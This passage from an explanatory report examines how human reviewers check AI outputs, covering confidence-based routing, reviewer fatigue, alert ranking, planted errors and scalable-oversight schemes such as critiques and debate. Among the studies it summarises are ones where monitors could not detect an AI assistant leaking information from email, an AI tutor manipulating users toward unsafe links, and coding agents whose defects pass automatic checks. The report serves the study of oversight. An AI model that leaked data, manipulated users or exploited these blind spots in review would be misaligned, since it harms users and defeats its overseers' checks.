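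*Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found smaller gains than Jain and colleagues did. It identifies routing decisions to people when it matters as part of the main bottleneck.

### Dividing a fixed amount of review

A threshold may send reviewers more or fewer outputs than they have time to check. When time is short, the office should rank outputs by expected gain per minute of review. Suppose a person is 20 percentage points more accurate than the AI on one kind of output but needs ten minutes to check each one, and is 8 points more accurate on another kind that takes two minutes. In an hour, the person could check six outputs of the first kind, gaining 1.2 right answers on average, or 30 of the second, gaining 2.4.

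With several reviewers, it may be impossible to send every output to the person best at checking it, because each person can only check so many. For example, two reviewers might have 50 contracts and 50 invoices to check, with time for 50 documents each. The first gets 96% of contracts and 98% of invoices right, and the second gets 70% of contracts and 95% of invoices right. The first reviewer is better at both, but should take the contracts, where the difference between them is larger. This gives an average of 95.5 right answers in total, compared with 84 if they swap.

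Alves and colleagues built a system, DeCCaF, that solves this problem for larger teams. One model estimates the AI's chance of being right on each case, and another uses past decisions to estimate each person's. The second model needs only one person's decision on each past case, which is what most offices have. A solver then assigns a batch of cases, such as a day's work, to minimise the expected loss from errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. The office sets the capacities when it runs the solver, so it can change them when someone is away without retraining the models.

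DeCCaF was tested on applications to open bank accounts, of which about 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert system first flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF then divided these about equally among nine simulated fraud analysts and an AI classifier. In one scenario, missing a fraud counted as 17.5 times as bad as rejecting an honest applicant. The table counts each missed fraud as 1.

| Who decided the flagged applications | Cost of errors per 100 |
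|---|---|
| AI classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned at random | 4.0 |
| Analysts and classifier, earlier deferral method | 3.63 |
| Analysts and classifier, DeCCaF | 3.4 |

Across six scenarios with different alert rates and costs, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It was significantly better than the earlier method in five. In the sixth, which had the lowest cost for false rejections and the fewest alerts, it did no better than random assignment. One likely reason is that the estimates of which analysts would be right were no better than chance in the scenarios where false rejections had the lowest cost.

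The analysts were simulated, with accuracy that varied with the features of each application, so the test shows that the method can exploit such differences if they exist. Real analysts may differ in ways that are harder to predict. Alves and colleagues also point out that good routing could make the best analyst look bad, because that person would get the hardest cases. They suggest giving everyone some cases at random, which allows fair comparison and provides new training data. If the random cases included some outputs that the AI was sure about, they would also reveal confident errors that no one would review under a threshold.

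### Reviewers who tire

DeCCaF limits how many cases a person receives but assumes that they judge the last case as accurately as the first. If people tire, each additional output can reduce their accuracy on the others. Suppose a 51st output lowers a reviewer's accuracy on each of the other 50 by 0.2 percentage points. The reviewer then gets 0.1 fewer of those 50 right on average, so the 51st is worth sending only if the reviewer's chance of getting it right is more than about 10 percentage points higher than the AI's.

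Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system, FALCON, to make this trade-off. It uses the current case and the number of cases the person has already handled to assign the case to either the person or the AI. Training rewards correct answers and penalises FALCON when the share of cases it sends to the person falls outside a chosen range. FALCON can learn to save the reviewer's effort for later cases, or to rely more on the AI once the reviewer is tired.

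The reviewers were again simulated. Their accuracy rose as they warmed up, then fell along an S-shaped curve as they tired. In one example with 100 cases, accuracy rose from 90% to 100% over the first five, dropped to about 85% by the 38th and leveled off near 70%. In the simulation, cases that the AI handled caused no fatigue, and reviewers didn't recover until the next session.

Zhang and colleagues compared methods by their average accuracy over all escalation rates, from sending the person nothing to sending everything. On a standard set of photographs, FALCON averaged 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best older method. On three other sets of images, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. FALCON's lead grew with reviewers' fatigue. When the methods could train on the specific fatigue pattern, the lead on the photographs was 0.8 points for reviewers who stayed accurate, 3.8 for those who tired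 normally and 5.0 for those who tired fast.

These figures probably make routing in general look better than it is. A simulated reviewer's chance of error depended only on how many cases they had handled, so an image that was hard for the AI was no harder for the reviewer. In several of the experiments described earlier, people also did worse on the cases that were hard for the AI. Zhang and colleagues ran one simulation using a decline measured in real readers, whose detection rate in a mammography study fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best, but the images were of colon tissue and the reviewer was simulated to follow that decline.

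*Oversight Has a Capacity*, the June 2026 paper on AI agents that ask for approval, considers how many actions a system should send to a tiring reviewer. Its single author, Emre Turan, labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent, 83 of which needed approval or should have been blocked. A language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

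reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer is perfect for the first C actions, then loses two percentage points with each further one, and reaches a floor of 20% after 40 more.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that got through at that rate | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
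|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 actions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 actions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating fewer actions than the safest rate let more dangerous ones go ahead without review, while escalating more wore the reviewer out and led to more dangerous actions being approved. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and says the result follows from that assumption. The assumed decline is also very steep, with the simulated reviewer losing 80 points over 40 actions, whereas the mammogram readers lost 12 over 100 readings. If the decline were as gradual as theirs, the safest rate could be much closer to 100%.

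The 64% and 72% figures also aren't sensible targets for ordinary work, because two-thirds of these actions were dangerous or needed approval. We don't yet know how quickly people tire when reviewing agents' actions.

People can disagree even about which actions deserve review. Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label the 125 actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these imitations, but an office would still have to decide how much risk to accept before choosing which actions to send to a person.

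### One reader or two: the Swedish mammography trial

The largest test of routing described here was a randomised trial with real patients in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial compared this with a system in which an AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

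The trial involved 105,934 women aged 40 to 74. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that for half of them, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University, where many of the researchers work.

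*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader. If the rest went to two, the average was 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives nearly the same reduction in reading workload, 44.2%, from an earlier analysis of the trial. That analysis found 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group.

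The final results added interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that the AI system was not appreciably worse on this measure, and it did.

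Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found. It was 80.5% in the AI group (6.4 of every 7.95) and about 74% in the other group (5.0 of every 6.76). The medical reference service epocrates gives the second figure as 73.8%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

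The trial tested the whole system, so it can't show how much the routing contributed to the better detection. Removing the second reader from nine mammograms in ten is unlikely to have increased detection by itself. The routing accounts for most of the saved work, but much of the improvement in detection may come from the AI's marks.

The score also had less influence than in the fact-checking experiment, where no person looked at a sentence with a high score. In Sweden, at least one person read every mammogram, and the score decided only whether to add another reader. The guaranteed human reading protected women whose cancers received low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening records, found that the software version used in Sweden gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0%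 of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged at 44.5%.

Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, so a second reader might not have found them all. The cancers found at screening are a clearer test, because radiologists did detect them. The older version gave about one in eight of them a score below 10. If such scores had meant no human reading, nobody would have looked at those mammograms.

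## How should a long queue of flags be arranged?

Routing sends fewer outputs to the reviewer, who may still not have time for all of them. An office can shorten the queue by removing flags that need no action and merging those that share a cause. It then has to decide the order of the remaining flags, and which of them can interrupt other work and which can wait. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security, describes the same sequence, in which teams filter alerts before ranking the rest. Most evidence on these choices comes from hospitals and security teams, so it applies to AI review by analogy.

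### Removing alarms that call for no action

Checking a flag wastes time if it can't change what the reviewer does. ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms* describes how Boston Medical Center applied this principle to heart monitors in one cardiology unit. Many "warning" alarms sounded for small changes in heart rate and stopped by themselves when the rate recovered. Nurses often waited for them to stop without addressing the cause, so the alarms kept coming back.

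The hospital turned some warnings into silent messages on the screen and raised others to "crisis" alarms, which nurses had to act on every time. If a crisis alarm proved unimportant, the nurse adjusted the settings to suit the patient, with a second nurse's agreement. The hospital also changed electrodes daily and widened the normal range for heart rate from 50–120 to 45–130 beats a minute. During the six-week trial, audible alarms fell by 89%, from nearly 90,000 a week to just under 10,000.

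ECRI, a patient-safety organisation that had shortlisted the project for an award, reports no harm to patients. But serious events are rare, so one unit could easily see no increase in six weeks even if the risk had risen. *Effect of altered alarm settings on patient adverse events*, the registration for a trial in intensive care, says harm to patients was "not rigorously studied" after an earlier alarm reduction.

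Percentages can also make a reduction look better than it was. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, observed an Iranian intensive-care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after workshops on preventing needless alarms. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, and the share of all alarms that got an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. But that share rose because there were fewer alarms. The number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245, even though the number of true alarms nearly doubled.

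The same thing happened when a Baltimore hospital stopped showing drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), the share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. Among orders with a single alert, staff accepted 2.1% of interaction alerts before the change and 3.9% after, but the number they accepted fell from 398 to 175. Some of the removed alerts had probably led staff to cancel an order. The study didn't measure harm to patients, so we can't tell whether those cancellations mattered. The change also didn't free up attention for other warnings, since acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7% and acceptance of allergy alerts fell.

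A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive-care units gives better evidence because it measured which drugs patients received. The units switched in random order to a system that showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that after the switch, patients received 12–14% fewer of these combinations and had shorter stays in intensive care. But only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so part of the benefit may have come from adding good alerts rather than removing poor ones.

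Someone also has to do the removing, and busy staff may not get round to it. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* (Fidler, Pelter and colleagues, 2017) found that staff had adjusted the limits for only 51% of patients with heart-rate alarms. The first adjustment typically came after 17.9 hours, and the changes were too small to reduce the alarms. In one case, a nurse lowered a limit from 50 to 48 beats a minute, and 41 more alarms followed in 2.6 hours.

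It may be more efficient to look for the few sources that produce most of the alarms. Stemler's *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* cites research in which 9–25% of patients accounted for most alarms on hospital wards. An office that reviews AI outputs could likewise count its flags by document type or field, and might find that one badly scanned form produces half of them.

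Results vary a good deal between hospitals. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* that new settings and staff training were not enough. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 publications in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* and found no proof that combining several measures works better than using one. They also found little direct evidence about how well staff watched over patients afterwards, which would show any rise in missed events.

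### Merging flags with one cause

If a tool groups the doubtful totals in the earlier financial report under the exchange rate they depend on, the reviewer can check the rate once and then only has to confirm the arithmetic.

The saving from merging flags depends on how many share a cause. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, hospital pharmacists judged 1,799 drug alerts and found only 105 both correct and relevant to the patient. They took no action on eight of these. The other 97 led to 86 interventions, because several alerts sometimes called for the same step, such as a heart tracing for a patient on several drugs that affect heart rhythm. Perfect merging would have removed about 11 of the useful alerts, while perfect filtering would have removed the 1,694 that were incorrect or irrelevant.

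Grouping can also show that several weak signs add up to a strong one. Security teams do this with risk-based alerting, which combines alerts about the same computer or user. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic. Each may be harmless, but all three on one machine within a day might mean that malware is stealing data.

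Grouping flags is risky because a reviewer may check one and dismiss the rest. Suppose software groups five flags because they look similar, although their causes are unrelated and each has a 10% chance of being real. The chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If there is a real error, a reviewer who checks one flag and clears all five will usually miss it. Software should therefore merge flags only when one check can settle them all, and should let the reviewer open each one.

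### Ranking by harm avoided per minute

Many tools put the output with the lowest confidence at the top of the queue. This ignores how much harm an error would do and how long the check takes. A better measure is

value per minute = p × k × m / t

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, k the chance that the reviewer will catch the error, m the harm if nobody catches it, and t the checking time in minutes.

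Suppose an office has six flags and a reviewer who always catches an error when checking for it (k = 1).

| Flagged item | Chance of error | Harm if missed | Minutes to check | Harm avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street name in an internal note | 60% | $10 | 4 | $1.50 |
| Market figure in a newsletter | 50% | $40 | 10 | $2 |
| Product description | 40% | $50 | 5 | $4 |
| Clause in a contract | 20% | $1,500 | 15 | $20 |
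| Court deadline in a translated letter | 10% | $2,000 | 2 | $100 |
| Account number on a payment | 5% | $5,000 | 3 | $83 |

With 20 minutes available, a reviewer who starts with the lowest-confidence flags checks the street name, the market figure and the product description. This takes 19 minutes, finds 1.5 errors on average and avoids $46 of expected harm. A reviewer who ranks them by value per minute checks the deadline, the account number and the clause. This takes 20 minutes and finds 0.35 errors on average, but avoids $750 of expected harm, about 16 times as much. A manager who counted the errors found would wrongly prefer the first order.

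The difference is this large because the harms vary widely. If all six errors were equally harmful, the best use of 20 minutes would be the three checks that the confidence order gives. The estimates of harm can be rough, though. A wrong clause would still rank third if it cost $500 instead of $1,500.

The ranking can also go wrong when a long check doesn't fit the remaining time. With 18 minutes, the reviewer would check the deadline and the account number, have too little time left for the clause, and spend the rest on minor items, avoiding $476 of harm. Skipping the deadline and checking the account number and the clause would avoid $550.

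Security teams have the most experience of ranking long queues. In one company that Uetz and colleagues studied, a single detection tool raised 15,060 alerts in a week. Reviewing them at one minute each would take an analyst 251 hours. The researchers scored each alert by the severity of the rule that triggered it, and by whether it was rare, irregular in timing, or close to many other alerts or many kinds of alert.

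On eight sets of alerts, this combined score had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. Under the usual assumption that scores are normally distributed, a threshold that let through 10% of the false alerts would catch about 76% of the real ones with the combined score and about 32% with severity alone. Most of the data came from test networks and no analysts took part, so the experiment measured the ranking, not how analysts would use it. Companies that use the method have reported 80% fewer alerts, and in one case an 800-fold reduction, but these figures don't show how many attacks the companies missed.

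Uetz and colleagues assumed that every alert takes the same time to check, because they knew of no accepted way to estimate this. An office that records how long its checks take could use those times instead. Harm also matters, since a missed attack and a needless investigation have very different consequences, as *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) points out.

Any ranking puts some important flags too low, and flags at the bottom of a queue that is always full never get checked. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) compared three methods of ranking security alerts and found that they put largely different groups of alerts first. An office could therefore spend part of its time checking the top of a second list, ranked by a different method.

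Automatic closing makes the blind spots harder to notice. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past decisions and automatically closes harmless alerts, and cites low reported miss rates for such systems. But a system that imitates analysts may also learn to close alerts about the kinds of attack they overlooked.

### Interrupting only for the top tier

A ranked list works when the reviewer chooses when to open it. Some errors can't wait, so the tool has to interrupt the reviewer, but interruptions are effective only if they are rare.

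*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. Only the first displayed its alerts differently according to severity. Prescribers accepted 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe interactions, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's system blocked those orders. Moderate alerts allow a fairer comparison because prescribers could override them, and acceptance was still higher at the first hospital, at 29% compared with 10%. However, the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

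Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston later did the opposite when it bought new software. Its old system blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, used a pop-up to ask for a reason for moderate ones, and displayed mild ones as a line of text. The new system used pop-ups for everything. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) found that interruptions rose from about 2 per 100 orders to about 11, while acceptance fell from 30.7% to 6.2%. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.6 accepted alerts per 100 orders before and 0.7 after, so clinicians were changing prescriptions about as often as before, but with more than five times as many interruptions.

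Acceptance of the most severe alerts also fell, from 100% when clinicians had no choice to 8.4%. The new system used a longer list of drug interactions, but this doesn't fully explain the fall, because acceptance also dropped for the same pairs of drugs. For example, clinicians accepted 31.7% of the old system's warnings about combining the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin, but 17.9% of the new system's.

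The hospital then hid the mildest alerts unless a clinician asked for them. This halved the interruptions, but acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. Wright and colleagues conclude that the number of alerts probably mattered less than their timing and the weak distinction between severe and mild ones. They did not assess whether each response was right for the patient, so their figures can't show how many injuries followed.

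When a tier blocks an action, the reviewer can't overrule a wrong flag, so blocking suits only errors that are almost never acceptable. Designers also have to agree on what belongs in each tier, and *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports no clear consensus even on how many levels of severity there should be. Demoting a flag is also risky, because people may take a mild warning to mean that all is well, as students did in the experiments with graded alarms.

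Designers could choose which flags go in the top tier by the action each one requires. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes a system that interrupts doctors only when they should stop a drug, avoid starting one or adjust a dose. An AI agent could interrupt its user before sending an email or deleting a file, and put its doubts about a draft in a list for the user to read later.

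### Delaying and batching the rest

Hospital monitors can wait a few seconds before sounding an alarm, and stay silent if the patient recovers in that time. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* used 94,575 hours of recordings to predict how many low-oxygen alarms each patient would cause per day.

| Delay before the alarm sounds | Limit at 81% oxygen | Limit at 85% | Limit at 89% |
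|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.9 | 4.8 | 28.8 |
| 40 seconds | 0.6 | 2.7 | 17.5 |

Hospitals have seen similar reductions in practice. *An Evidence Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance* reports that lowering the limit from 90% to 88% cut one unit's oxygen alarms by 63%, and a 15-second delay cut another's by 60%. But recordings alone can't show which delays are safe. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that its projections don't show which silenced alarms would have become more serious.

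Sparse alarms can still protect patients. Dartmouth's hospital in New Hampshire monitored surgical patients continuously but set the oxygen alarm limit at 80%, with a 15-second delay. Dartmouth (2010) reported that emergency rescue calls fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient days. It credited the monitoring system as a whole, so the result doesn't show that these settings were better than more sensitive ones. Even with this low limit, staff received 4.1 alerts per patient per day, half of them a nuisance, according to *Vital sign monitoring with continuous pulse oximetry and wireless clinical notification*.

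For AI outputs, a delay removes flags only if the doubt can be resolved without the reviewer. A coding agent may run its tests a minute later and fix its own mistake, but a doubtful date in a finished letter will stay doubtful until someone checks it. Flags of the second kind can still be held and reviewed together, which saves time because the reviewer has to get back into the work only once. If a document has six flags, each check takes two minutes and 23 seconds, and each return to the document takes another minute to find it and recall what it is about, then reviewing the flags separately takes about 20 minutes. Reviewing them together takes about 15.

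With hourly batches, a flag waits half an hour on average before the reviewer starts, so batching suits work that nobody is waiting for. Batching can also encourage blanket approval. The new software at Brigham and Women's showed all its alerts together when the clinician signed the orders, and one click could override them all. A review tool that batches flags should require a separate answer to each.

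### Measures that keep checking real

Even with a well-arranged queue, a reviewer may approve outputs without checking them. One remedy is to ask for the reviewer's own judgement before showing the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people and a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to ask for it or wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

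Later experiments with AI advice show that making a first judgement does not always prevent errors. People in Chen and colleagues' diabetes experiment all answered before they saw the AI's suggestion, but they still often followed wrong advice. They rejected good advice even more often, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. A first judgement also means doing the task without the AI's answer, which an office has time for only with its most important outputs. Showing the evidence without the AI's verdict, as Jain and colleagues did, may keep the reviewer's judgement independent with less work.

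Planted errors measure how many errors a reviewer misses, which ordinary records can't. Airport security services use them when they insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. Anthropic's test of permission prompts did much the same with an AI agent's requests, and revealed a low catch rate that approval figures alone could not have shown. That was a single experiment, however, and routinely checking AI reviewers with planted errors is still an idea borrowed from other fields.

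An office would need to plant a fair number of errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the true catch rate could be from about 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71–87%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the measured catch rate will be too high, and software must remove any that the reviewer misses before the output goes out. Planted errors take time, but they might make reviewers more alert by making errors less rare. Adding 12 planted errors to the 116 flags in the running example would raise the share of flags with an error from 16% to 23%.

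Someone has to check unflagged outputs to find what the flagging system has missed, because neither planted errors nor a good ranking will reveal it. In the study of drug alerts, pharmacists who reviewed patients' whole medication lists made 158 interventions that no alert had prompted, compared with 86 prompted by alerts. This was a full review rather than a random sample, but it shows how much a reviewer who opens only the flags can miss.

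Random samples take less effort but have to be large when errors are rare. In the running example, 2 of the 884 unflagged outputs are wrong, and a random sample of 50 has only an 11% chance of including either. If a sample contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 divided by the sample size. That limit is 6% for a sample of 50, and it falls to 0.3% if reviewers check 50 outputs a day for 20 days and find no errors.

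A reviewer working through today's queue can't do much with such figures. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this real-time work from "systemic oversight", in which people look at results over days or weeks and then retrain the AI or change how people use it. Samples and planted errors are most useful for systemic oversight, because the people doing it can move a threshold or give reviewers more time.

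Shift limits come from vigilance research, which doesn't give a maximum number of minutes for AI review. An office could set its own limit by planting errors at random points in each reviewer's shift and seeing when the catch rate starts to fall.

A second reader has more direct support, from breast screening and from Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, where the majority vote of several raters did better than a single rater. The benefit depends on whether the readers miss different errors. If each catches 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%. If the second reader catches only half of what the first missed, the total is 90%. People added almost nothing to Anthropic's automated check because they missed nearly everything it had missed.

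The second reader should therefore work without seeing the first reader's decision. Reading all 116 flags again, at four minutes each, would take another 7.7 hours and find at most about three more of the 18 errors. If the office has only an hour for second readings, it can cover about 15 flags and should choose those where a missed error would do the most harm.

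## Can scalable oversight rely on people acting on model uncertainty?

An office that gets 116 flags a day can rank them, merge some and set aside an hour for second readings. Scalable oversight has to work under harder conditions. Developers also use people's verdicts to train models, so a model can learn from a reviewer's mistakes.

Most scalable oversight schemes use AI for the bulk of the checking and reserve human attention for a few points, but they differ in their assumptions about what a person can do at those points.

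| Scheme | What the person has to notice | What the person has to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI raters that pass on doubtful cases | Nothing at first, because software selects the cases | Whether the AI's verdict is right, on cases that are harder than average |
| Task decomposition | Whether the parts still add up to the original question | Each small part |
| AI critiques | Faults that the critique leaves out | Whether each complaint is real |
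| Debate between AIs | The point on which the disagreement turns | Which side's argument holds up |
| Approval of agents' actions | A dangerous request among many safe ones | What the action will do, given the rest of the plan |

Confidence scores select the cases for AI raters and can select the parts in task decomposition. In the other schemes, a complaint, a disagreement or a request for permission serves as a flag.

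In an early test of AI critiques, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries, and readers who saw the criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Readers still have to reject trivial or invented complaints, although in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), people working with an AI critic made fewer such complaints than the critic did alone. A critique also can't help readers find a flaw it doesn't mention, and Saunders and colleagues suspect that even large models have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques.

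In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges. The judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technical subject, such as supersonic aviation, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The starting figures are low because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the subject. Still, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

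As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, mathematical guarantees for debate need only a few human judgements, but they treat those judgements as correct by definition. If a protocol relied on three independent judgements and a person got each right nine times in ten, all three would be right only 73% of the time. The paper's own guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and both rates must be supplied for each application.

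Another approach is to supervise each step of an AI's reasoning, which works best when a person or program can check each step separately, as in mathematics. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that open-ended agent work often lacks such steps, and calls it too early to rank the oversight schemes for agents in real use.

### A test on nine sets of questions

Jain and colleagues' gain from routing came from one task, fact-checking. In *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would extend to other tasks. They gathered 1,886 items from nine sets of questions, covering expert knowledge, factual search, long texts and deception by AI. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer as its response. Three to five people also answered each item, drawn from more than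 420 recruited online.

The researchers left out one set because the AI got 98.3% of it right. They used 40% of the remaining items to choose thresholds and tested the results on the other 952.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 43.5% |
| Majority of people | 49.9% |
| AI | 68.9% |
| AI, with some doubtful items sent to people | 69.3% |

The gain of 0.4 percentage points amounts to four items. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain that small, so the study can't confirm that routing helped.

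People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so even perfect routing between them would have raised accuracy to only about 78%. Routing by confidence achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain.

Confidence was least useful on deception tasks, a central concern of AI safety research. In 306 transcripts, a model had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, for example by leaking information while organising someone's email. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating the model's confidence. On these transcripts, all of them had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, and recalibration can't fix that. The best method reached 0.81 on a sample from the whole benchmark. In one of the three deception sets, the model was wrong about 40% of the time while its confidence stayed high.

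People could still help detect deception. In one set, an AI tutor tried to talk its user into something unsafe, such as opening a suspicious link. People's majority vote was right on 50 of the 60 test items and the AI was right on 49, but they tended to make different mistakes. People were better at recognising manipulation, and the AI was better at recognising technical threats. A good router could have used this difference, but the AI's confidence did not show which items to send to people.

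### Two candidates or nine subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the items where the AI was least confident (122 in the test set). The first showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI alone (37.7%). The gain was 17.4 points on items the AI had got right, but only 5.3 points (not significant) on items it had got wrong. People also tended to choose the first answer even when the second was correct.

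In the other version, the AI split each item into an average of 8.86 subtasks and asked people for help with any where its confidence was below 0.8. These made up 20% of the subtasks, or nearly two per item. The AI then combined all the answers into one.

On 20 questions that required web searches, people answered almost half the subtasks. Majority-vote accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for people working without help and 30% for the AI alone. Accuracy rose more on questions about long stories, from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people contributed little to that rise, since they answered only one subtask in 200 and the AI alone also scored 62.5%.

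The method got all 17 deception items wrong. The AI had based its subtasks on the subject of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and had not included one for checking whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Reviewers could therefore have answered every subtask correctly without considering deception. Across all 122 items, majority votes were right 29.5% of the time with subtasks and 35.2% without help.

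Experts might do better than these raters, especially on the science questions, which require knowledge most people lack. The results come from a single small model. A stronger model would probably make fewer errors for people to correct, and its confidence might be a better or worse guide to where those errors are.

### When an agent's work looks finished

Reviewers can miss errors even when they are actively checking. In the October 2026 study *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew some Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the stated requirements. Participants had been told the checks covered only basic functions.

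They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The table shows how far they got by the usual route. They fixed the other two defects in other ways.

| Step reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
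| Fixed it | 26 |

The largest loss came between the first two steps, where people checked the code but didn't test anything specific to the task. For example, one program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants were usually confident even when they left the defect in place, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those tasks. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time may have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that working longer would have revealed more defects.

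A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task the agent did correctly came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that alertness fades so quickly.

The agent showed no confidence scores, so the study doesn't test whether a score would have helped. But it suggests that a general warning would not be enough for many reviewers, since most were already checking something. The researchers propose that tools show which requirements the automatic checks have not tested.

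### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

More time does not guarantee better checking either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right, saw GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75%.

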